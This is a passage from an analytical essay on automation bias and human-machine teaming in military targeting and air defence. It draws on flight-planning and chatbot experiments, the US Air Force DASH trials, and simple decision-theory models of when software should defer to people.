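In the Cheyenne case, nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who drew their own. This suggests that the pilots who took the bad route had not simply trusted the computer and stopped thinking. Several considered going west but rejected that route because its last third had moderate turbulence at some altitudes. They saw no other good option, so they went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the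 storms beside it moved. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

These pilots held the alternative to a standard they did not apply to the computer's suggestion. Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation.

Drawing a route also made pilots look at different information. On the flight from Portland, they had to choose one leg at a time, and at one point they had to zoom in on the map to do so. They could then see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storms, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who received a finished route mostly viewed it on the national map, where it looked fine. They were judging whether the route was acceptable, while the pilots who drew their own had to think about where the storms might go. The program's route already depended on one interpretation of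 the weather, that the forecast was correct, and nothing about the route drew attention to that assumption.

The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee this effect on the Portland case. Designers who know about the problem in general can evidently still miss it in a particular situation.

Military tasks seem to show a similar effect. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had people choose targets with an imperfect aid. When the aid was fairly reliable, its occasional errors harmed their choices more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information.

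Withholding advice can also lead to worse decisions. In another of the flight-planning cases, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose routes into headwinds that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 took the better route. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot drew a detour around the whole storm that used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route, and another came up with the bad eastern route without the computer's help.

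### A chatbot that gave wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

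The results below come from 359 people in a laboratory, all but 121 of whom could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

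People who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Having it also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident.

The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have been wrong on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

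Shaw and Nave call the tendency to adopt an artificial intelligence's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But their main measure is whether people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, which does not distinguish those who simply copied it from those who studied its explanation and found it convincing. The flight-planning experiment suggests that this distinction matters, since several pilots thought hard and still ended up with the computer's bad plan.

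If the chatbot is right half the time, people who have it answer about 51 per cent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people much worse at the cases it gets wrong, which may be the most important cases for an aid meant for emergencies.

### What a deadline does

Cummings argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of a deadline on 485 people, giving about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time.

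Gupta (2026) applies the result to military targeting in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper. He writes that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would defer to a faulty AI rather than override it.

People followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted) as without it (75 per cent). The main change was among people who rejected the advice, who were less likely to then find the right answer themselves. In the combined data from all three experiments, the time limit reduced the share of cases in which people overrode a wrong answer and solved the puzzle by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent. The share in which they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 14 per cent.

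The tripled odds are those of following the chatbot rather than correctly overriding it, so they rose mostly because correct overrides became rarer. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly a tenfold increase in the odds.

Doubting the machine may not be enough for a crew with half a minute to decide, because an operator who correctly suspects that it has mislabeled an object as hostile still has to work out what the object is.

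A deadline also makes a good aid more useful. Without the chatbot, people answered 47 per cent of the puzzles correctly with unlimited time and 33 per cent with the time limit. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71 per cent correctly when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

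### Payment and feedback

People did better when they had a reason to be careful and could learn from their mistakes. In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92 per cent compared with 88, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

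Participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers, even though the feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Armies can reward careful work, but feedback is harder to provide when nobody finds out who was in the vehicle.

### Rare errors and the cost of checking

Users have fewer chances to notice errors in a more reliable aid than in a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and checking the aid starts to look like a waste of time.

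Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations in a shift, one in a thousand is wrong, and checking each takes a minute. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes and would find, on average, one error every five shifts. Most people would soon check less, and in many jobs that would be sensible.

But the operator has learned this error rate from ordinary conditions, and it is a poor guide to how often the aid will be wrong in conditions it was not designed for.

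People also pay less attention when errors are rare, as Hawley concluded about the Patriot crews. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already written in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers who had to detect conflicts between aircraft. With reliable automation, the controllers found conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance fell significantly. They seem to have realised that the imperfect automation was less useful, because they felt more confident about working without it, but this did not prevent the drop in performance.

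The controllers tended to do slightly worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Such a difference would make sense, because a false alarm points controllers to something they can check, while a missed conflict requires them to search a screen that looks normal.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's main argument is that designers automate partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs unusual skill but has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand every day. Hawley later found that people were left with similar tasks on Patriot.

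The first people to supervise an automated system have usually done the work themselves, which can hide for a while how much their checking depends on that experience. Bainbridge warned that later generations may never acquire the skills the system needs. An army might therefore introduce a decision aid, find that its experienced officers catch most of the errors, and wrongly conclude that human checking will keep working after those officers retire.

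Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that once doctors were used to having artificial intelligence during colonoscopies, they became worse at detecting problems without it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. It is only indirect evidence about military judgment.

A loss of judgment could be harder to notice than a loss of manual skill. An air force can see when its pilots land badly, but an analyst who has stopped questioning sources may produce good reports for months because the sources are usually right. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, discussed the false report about the Chinese ship with Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said that bad intelligence officers failed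 to question their data long before artificial intelligence, but she thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

### When people reject sound advice

In some tasks, human intervention is the main danger. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. They do this because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely.

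In the laboratory experiment with the chatbot, people rejected about 7 per cent of its right answers and followed about 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Whether excessive trust or excessive doubt causes more errors also depends on how often the aid is right.

If people responded in the same way to an aid that is right 990 times out of 1,000, they would reject about 72 sound recommendations and follow about 8 bad ones. At these rates, rejecting good advice becomes the more common error once the aid is right more than about 92 per cent of the time. That figure is only rough, because real users would probably reject less advice from a better aid. Even so, a small amount of distrust can cause many errors when nearly all the advice is good.

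The more common error isn't necessarily the more harmful one. One of the eight bad recommendations might be to attack an airliner, and one of the 72 sound ones might be a warning of a real missile.

People can also ignore advice by never asking for it. In the same experiment, participants left the chatbot closed on almost half of the puzzles, and they got 29 per cent wrong even when it would have given them the right answer. They could not have known beforehand that it would be right, so leaving it closed may have been reasonable.

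Shaw and Nave cite earlier research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make an error. They also cite Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's in structured tasks. A crew might therefore come to distrust a system that often makes visible but harmless errors, and keep trusting one that makes serious errors nobody notices.

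How much people know about AI may also affect whether they trust it too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested members of the public in nine countries on an identification task with a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a sceptical recruit too trusting, though the study compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

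### From the laboratory to trained crews

None of these experiments tested serving air defence crews with a faulty aid. The closest results, from pilots and controllers, suggest that skilled people can still miss an aid's mistakes. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' flying experience and their performance, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest one.

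Experience with the specific aid might help more. The pilots had trained on the flight-planning program for only about an hour and a half, but a military crew can train on its system for months and learn where it tends to fail. Kahn thinks armed forces may be unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they control their users' training and procedures and can test systems before deploying them. That control is an advantage if they use it well, but the Army used it to teach its Patriot crews to trust the software.

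The puzzle experiments differ from military work in ways that could make people seem either better or worse at noticing errors than a crew would be. Participants had little at stake and no colleagues to consult, so a crew might check more carefully. But a puzzle is much easier to check than a radar track. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices in a few seconds, whereas an operator who doubts a hostile label may need information that is not on the screen. Waiting is also safe in a laboratory, while a crew may believe that it will die if it waits. The chatbot figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how many bad targets an officer would approve.

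A better test would place serving crews in a realistic simulator, add errors at the rate expected in service, and vary whether the recommendation appears before or after the crew's own assessment. But if one recommendation in a thousand is wrong and a crew receives 200 a shift, researchers would need 250 shifts to observe 50 errors. Adding errors more often would shorten the test, but it might make the crew more alert than on an ordinary shift.

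## Do people and machines decide better together?

Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and machines so that each covers the other's weaknesses. The basic argument for it is that people and machines can correct each other if they make different mistakes.

Suppose an officer and a program each correctly identify 80 out of 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they are both right about 64 aircraft and both wrong about 4. They disagree about the other 32, and each time one of them is right. If the officer can always tell which, the team identifies 96 aircraft correctly. If the officer can tell three times out of four, the team identifies 88. If the officer has to guess, the team identifies 80, the same as the officer or the program alone.

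Pairing a person with a machine improves decisions only if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell which to believe. A new threat can undermine both conditions. An officer who sees only the tracks the software has already sorted may make the same mistake as the software, and then there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

### Evidence from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone, and how well they did together. The paper expressed the resulting 370 comparisons in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

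The human-machine teams beat people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would beat about 74 per cent of people working alone, but only about 41 per cent of results from the better partner.

The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the machine, the team beat both by 0.46. When the machine was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate software for different tasks, with these results:

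| Task | Machine alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The figures fit this explanation, if we assume that the person's mistakes and the machine's were unrelated. Only one of the two was right on roughly 48 per cent of the reviews, and the team got about 60 per cent of those right, compared with 69 per cent if it had always followed the machine. Only one was right on about 36 per cent of the bird images, and the team got about 86 per cent of those right.

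The kind of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, such as friend or enemy. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though there were only 34 such comparisons and the true gain could be zero. This is mildly encouraging for planning, which is more like creating something than choosing from fixed options.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 of them, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the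 AI alone. Combining a person's judgment with a model's is evidently still a problem, even with better models.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 review, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to be conclusive. The newer evidence is stronger but still a correlation, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained its answers.

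Comparing a human-machine team with whichever partner does better alone is also a demanding test. Researchers find out which partner was better after scoring the answers, but a commander facing a new kind of attack has to choose which to rely on beforehand. A machine that is usually the better partner may be the worse one in that attack.

Suppose a machine is right in 98 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of new ones, and adding a person changes these figures to 95 and 50 per cent. If all errors are equally bad, the team is better only when more than about 9 per cent of cases are new. If errors in new cases are ten times as bad, the team is better when more than about 1 per cent are new. A team that does slightly worse on average can therefore still be worth having if the person improves results in new cases, but the pooled experiments do not show whether people do.

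### DASH-2

The US Air Force has tested its personnel working with machines in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It reported that software made planning seven times faster in the first trial, in 2025, without adding mistakes.

DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand and had two weeks to build software to help them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three.

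Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In one example Claude gave, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would blind the sensor. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

Breaking Defense also calculates that the software produced plans 400 times faster than the people did, but this leaves out the time needed to check them. If an officer takes one minute to check each plan, the software and officer together produce about one checked plan a minute. The people produced one every 5.3 minutes, so the advantage falls to about fivefold. That is still a large gain, but any further gain would have to come almost entirely from faster checking.

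The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was as accurate as the people, and that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking all of the roughly 300 solutions per problem would take five hours at a minute each, so an officer would check only the most promising ones. The software would have to choose those, using the same model of the world that left out the clouds.

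In one case, a single adjustment to the software would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, so most of that program's errors probably had one cause. An engineer can easily fix such errors later, but a long list of options gives little protection when the decision is made, because many of the options can share the same flaw.

### DASH-3

In September 2025, DASH-3 gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain a wider range of problems. Some were routine, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were unusual, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

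Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's, according to the Air Force's own report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). The software took less than a minute and the people took about 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews usually work with real performance data on classified networks, but here they had unclassified approximations. They also had only an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure.

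Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the company behind the best software had converted all the spreadsheets and written instructions into a form its program could use. Part of the 97 per cent therefore reflects human work done before the test. An army could also do such work before a real campaign, but only for the weapons and threats it already knew about.

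The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of six companies' tools, so it is subject to the optimiser's curse. If six equally good tools each produced valid plans 85 per cent of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average about 93 per cent. Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a commander who buys an average tool shouldn't expect 97 per cent.

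The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which the software had handled poorly in DASH-2. Organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-3 is therefore poor evidence that the developers had fixed that weakness. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing these plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management.

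The 97 and 48 per cent figures compare plans from software with plans from people. They don't measure how well the two did together, which was the stated purpose of the series. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. A third figure, for the plans that crews finished with the software's help, would make the trial much more informative.

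### Do people cope better with novelty?

DASH-3 is evidence against the simple version of a common argument for keeping people involved, that they handle unfamiliar situations better than machines do. The problems were unfamiliar to both sides, and the best software did twice as well as the people. The people struggled largely because they had too much new information to remember, which is not a difficulty for a computer.

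However, the problems were new only to the participants. Other people had written them, compiled the relevant facts and decided what counted as a valid answer. With a truly new threat, the briefing itself might be wrong. An enemy missile might turn twice as sharply as the spreadsheet allows, for example, or the drifting ship might be bait. The software that made the best use of the briefing could then produce a polished plan that was wrong. People might notice the problem, but they could also miss it, as the crew of the Vincennes did despite having accurate data in front of them.

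A more defensible claim is that people can sometimes notice that a problem has been described wrongly, and can look for evidence missing from the briefing. The Air Force could test this by giving both sides a briefing containing a false assumption and measuring who finds it and how long that takes.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, in which crews used three programs in sequence. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the programs identified and categorised potential entities, matched them with suitable capabilities and generated plans. Captain Adam Sochia said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour by hand, but they could finish five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way.

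Errors add up when programs are linked in sequence. If each of the three programs is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the whole sequence is right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the sequence is right about 73 per cent of the time. Linking the programs also moves some of the interpretation from people to software, because the first program decides what the objects are.

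The crews in MASH also had to find flaws in the software's logic, with the developers sitting behind them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who said that the number and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week. The crews were gaining practice while the developers were improving the software, so either could explain the rise.

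Another DASH trial followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures, but Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to a real surprise and harder to score. The same month, the Army took COA-GPT, its research laboratory's planning program, to a large exercise in California. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the program's aims and design, but not how well it performed.

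### Judging before the machine does

One way to keep people interpreting is to have them commit to a judgment before they see the software's answer. The software then flags problems with that judgment instead of offering its own. This also keeps the person's mistakes more independent of the software's, which the argument for teaming requires, because an officer who sees the label "hostile" first is no longer giving a separate opinion.

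In the flight-planning experiment, such a critic could have flagged the headwinds that some pilots missed, without first showing them a ready-made route.

But a critic has the same blind spots as a planner. If it had relied on the forecasts, as the flight-planning program did, it might have flagged turbulence on the better route from Cheyenne and flagged nothing on the route between the storms. A pilot could easily take the lack of warnings as approval, as some Centcom staff seem to have done with Maven.

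The other problem is time. The DASH crews needed 16 to 19 minutes to make their plans, which is acceptable for attacking a building but too long for stopping a missile. A shorter version, which might take ten seconds, would ask the operator only what the object seems to be and why, and then show the software's label. It would reveal any disagreement between the operator and the software while there was still time to look into it, though it would not produce a better plan.

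### Showing several interpretations

Many planning programs offer a choice of plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system that would show commanders several plans, listing each one's strengths, weaknesses, chance of success, expected damage and reliability. The paper treats it as essential that the software explain how it reached these estimates.

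Several plans can all rest on the same interpretation, however, as ten ways of shooting down an aircraft all assume that it is an enemy. When Patriot shot down a Tornado in 2003, a more useful display would have shown two possible explanations, an incoming anti-radiation missile and a returning jet with a dead transponder. Both fitted the steep descent and the unanswered identification challenge. The display could then have listed ways to tell them apart, such as watching for a change in the flight path over the next few seconds or calling headquarters.

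Listing possible explanations would direct the crew's attention to the question that mattered, but if the right explanation is missing, a list of three can make the crew less likely to think of a fourth. A general-purpose language model could suggest more explanations than a fixed list contains, but it could also suggest more than the crew can investigate, such as twelve when they have two minutes.

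In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College gives a related reason for making uncertainty visible. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, so testers can count the software's mistakes and retrain it. Predicting an enemy's next move is a mystery. A plan based on a good prediction can fail, and one based on a bad prediction can succeed by luck, so past accuracy is a weaker reason to trust the software than it is for puzzles.

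Pfaff would instead assess how well the whole organisation of people and machines perceives its surroundings, explains them and adapts. This is sensible for a long campaign, in which commanders can compare their expectations with events and revise them. It is less helpful for the first attack of a new kind, because there are no earlier rounds to learn from.

### Declining to answer

Software can also pass uncertain cases to a person instead of answering them. The standard rule for when to do this comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters.

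Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $d$ the cost of deferring to a person, and $p$ the probability that the software's answer is right. A right answer costs nothing. The expected cost of answering is then $(1-p)L$, and deferring is cheaper when this exceeds $d$. The software should therefore defer when

$$p < 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and deferring to a person does 5, the software should answer only when it is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. If a missile is seconds away and the delay from deferring would do 60 units of harm, that threshold falls to 40 per cent.

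The rule works only if $p$ is the real probability that the label is right. Suppose an object of a new kind appears and the software reports 98 per cent confidence in its label, when such labels are right only 60 per cent of the time. The software answers because 98 per cent is above the 95 per cent threshold. The true expected cost of answering is 0.4 × 100 = 40, eight times the cost of deferring. A threshold of 99 per cent would catch this case, but it would also send the crew many ordinary tracks. It would not catch objects like the meteor in the earlier example, and separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs would catch only some of these.

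The expected loss from deferring also depends on how often the person is right. If the delay counts as a loss of 2 and the officer is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 2 + 10 = 12, and the threshold falls to 88 per cent. If the officer is right only half the time about new threats, the expected loss is 52 and the threshold is 48 per cent. Handing a hard case to a person is useful only if the person can do better with it, which usually requires information the software doesn't have.

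Deferrals may also come all at once. On a normal day a crew might get a few an hour. A raid by 30 drones of an unfamiliar type could produce 30 deferrals in one minute, when the crew has the least time to deal with them.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a more gradual version, in which the software's authority rises and falls during an operation. In their model, authority changes at the rate

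$$0.45\,T + 0.35\,S - 0.25\,\sigma$$

where $T$ is the operator's trust, $S$ is how far the operator and the software share the same picture of the situation, and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about the surroundings. They simulated the planning of a cyberattack on an air defence network in a coastal city, in which the planners had to weigh the military gain against harm to civilians.

The starting values were 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for the shared picture and 0.35 for uncertainty. At these values, the software's authority initially grows at a rate of 0.18, even though the scenario describes uncertainty as elevated. With the same trust and shared picture, uncertainty would have to exceed 1.07 before authority began to fall. In the simulation, the arrangement worked for about half an hour. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight could reduce the software's role, and the software abruptly lost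 its authority. Maathuis and Cools acknowledge that the balance is fragile when uncertainty is high.

Somebody has to choose the numbers and measure $\sigma$, and that matters more than the particular values. If the system doesn't detect that a situation is new, the uncertainty in the formula stays low and the software keeps its authority. Chow's rule fails for the same reason.

### Humans as handlers

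Crews can also learn how their software fails. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers treat opaque military AI the way a handler treats a combat dog. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience what it does well and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision.

Handlers would take part in training the system instead of receiving a finished product. They would see its data and mistakes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were suitable and could refuse to use it. Afterwards, they would help diagnose errors and have a say in retraining. Wood also wants handlers to bear responsibility for what the system does.

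The Go expert who learned to beat KataGo unaided is some evidence that people can learn a machine's weaknesses. An air defence crew that spent a month fooling its own software might also learn to recognise the conditions in which the software makes mistakes.

Wood describes several limits to the comparison with dogs. A dog's mistake affects one place, while networked software can repeat the same mistake on many weapons at once. A handler can learn to see when something like fear is about to make a dog fail. Handlers of software would need to learn quite different signs, because it fails from bad data, programming errors or electronic interference.

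An automated system may give its handler no signs to learn. A nervous dog usually behaves differently from a calm one, but a classifier's confidence can rise as an object becomes less like anything in its training data. Wood hopes that handlers will develop reliable gut feelings about their systems, and also says that people who know a system well will realise they can't be sure how it will behave somewhere new. That realisation is useful, but handlers still have to recognise that a situation is new.

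Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their machines. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, and of another who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a broken one for repair. Armies use such machines partly to keep people out of danger. Wood suggests keeping the same AI while treating the vehicle that carries it as replaceable, although this might move the attachment to the software.

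The proposal would also be hard to apply at scale. It suits a small unit with one system, but most of Maven's users could never take part in its development. Developers update software far more often than a dog changes its habits, and after each update a handler may have to learn a new set of weaknesses, as with KataGo. The Army would also have to keep handlers in their posts longer than it kept Patriot operators.

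## When should the machine be allowed to choose?

However well people and machines work together, an army must decide which of them makes the final choice. It can start by comparing how often each would be wrong in familiar situations and in new ones.

### A break-even test

Let $q$ be the chance that a situation lies outside the machine's design envelope. Inside the envelope, the machine's error rate is lower than a person's by $a$. Outside it, the person's error rate is lower by $b$. Leaving the choice to the machine therefore gains $a$ in a share $1-q$ of cases and loses $b$ in a share $q$. The machine is the better choice when

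$$(1-q)\,a > q\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose that inside the envelope the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a person 20 per cent, so $a$ is 0.15. Outside it, the machine is wrong 75 per cent of the time and the person 30 per cent, so $b$ is 0.45. The threshold is 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. If one case in ten is new, the machine is wrong 12 per cent of the time overall and the person 21 per cent. These figures don't describe any real system.

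This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If errors outside the envelope do ten times as much harm, $b$ is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to 0.15/4.65, or about 3 per cent. If one case in ten is new, the machine would still make little more than half as many errors as the person, but its errors would do about two-thirds more harm in total than the person's.

### The number nobody knows

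The test is easy to apply if you know $q$, but $q$ is hard to estimate from past records. Suppose a crew has been through 11 engagements, as many as American Patriot units had in 2003, and none was outside the envelope. $q$ could still be as high as 24 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). The crew would need more than 90 engagements, all inside the envelope, to show that $q$ is below 3 per cent, and even that estimate would assume that the next war will be like the last one.

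The enemy can also influence $q$. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that if a machine becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a clever opponent will try to change the problem. The more an army relies on a machine, the more reason its enemies have to look for situations the machine can't handle, so automating can itself raise $q$.

It is also uncertain whether $b$ is positive. The crew of the Vincennes misread a situation their equipment was tracking accurately, but in DASH-3 the best software outscored people on problems unfamiliar to both. If $b$ is negative, the formula favours the machine whatever the value of $q$. But a machine that is wrong 75 per cent of the time is a poor choice even if a person would be wrong 85 per cent of the time. It may be more sensible to hold fire or look for more information, if there is time.

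Automation can also reduce $b$, because operators who no longer do a task lose the experience they need to supervise it. Bainbridge warned of this, and an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks makes the same argument. If an army hands a task to a machine and its operators get so little practice that $b$ falls from 0.45 to 0.05, the threshold rises from 25 to 75 per cent. The test then favours the machine much more strongly, even though the machine has not improved.

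### When waiting kills

The best argument for more automation is that waiting for a person can also kill. The test above assumes that the person answers in time. If waiting causes the defence to fail in an extra share $d$ of cases, the threshold becomes

$$q < \frac{a+d}{a+b}$$

With the same illustrative figures and a $d$ of 0.30, the threshold rises from 25 to 75 per cent. If $d$ reaches 0.45, the machine should choose even when the situation is certain to be new. Deaths caused by delay are also easier to overlook. An inquiry can name the airmen whom a Patriot battery killed by mistake, but will find it much harder to identify the people who would have lived if an interceptor had launched twenty seconds earlier.

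However, waiting does harm only if the threat is real. Let $p$ be the chance that it is real, $L$ the number of deaths if it gets through, and $w$ the amount by which waiting reduces the chance of stopping it. Let $F$ be the number of deaths from shooting down a harmless aircraft, and $c$ the chance that a check would prevent this. Waiting costs $wpL$ lives on average and saves $c(1-p)F$, so firing at once is better when

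$$p > \frac{cF}{cF + wL}$$

Suppose that waiting reduces the chance of stopping a real threat by 0.3, and that a check catches half of the mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the threat is real. If the threat could kill 1,000 people in a barracks and the possible mistake is a jet with a crew of two, firing at once saves lives on average whenever $p$ is above 0.3 per cent. If the threat could kill 300 people on a warship and the possible mistake is an airliner with 290 on board, $p$ has to be above 62 per cent.

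The first result is less reasonable than it looks because the formula counts only deaths, leaving out the loss of air support and of the allies whose pilots are being killed. At a $p$ of 0.3 per cent, for every real missile they faced, the defenders would shoot down about 150 jets that a check would have spared. No air force would keep flying with such losses, and in 2003 the US Air Force restricted Patriot after far fewer.

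Another War on the Rocks article extends the argument about speed well beyond missile defence. It argues that robotic systems, cyber operations and electronic warfare are making war so fast and complex that advanced AI should shape command decisions too, even if commanders end up carrying out strategies they can't understand. This could be right if the strategies are good enough. But commanders who don't understand a strategy will find it hard to notice when one of its assumptions has become false. They also rarely have to make choices about a whole campaign in seconds, unless they choose to hurry.

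### What the published criteria say

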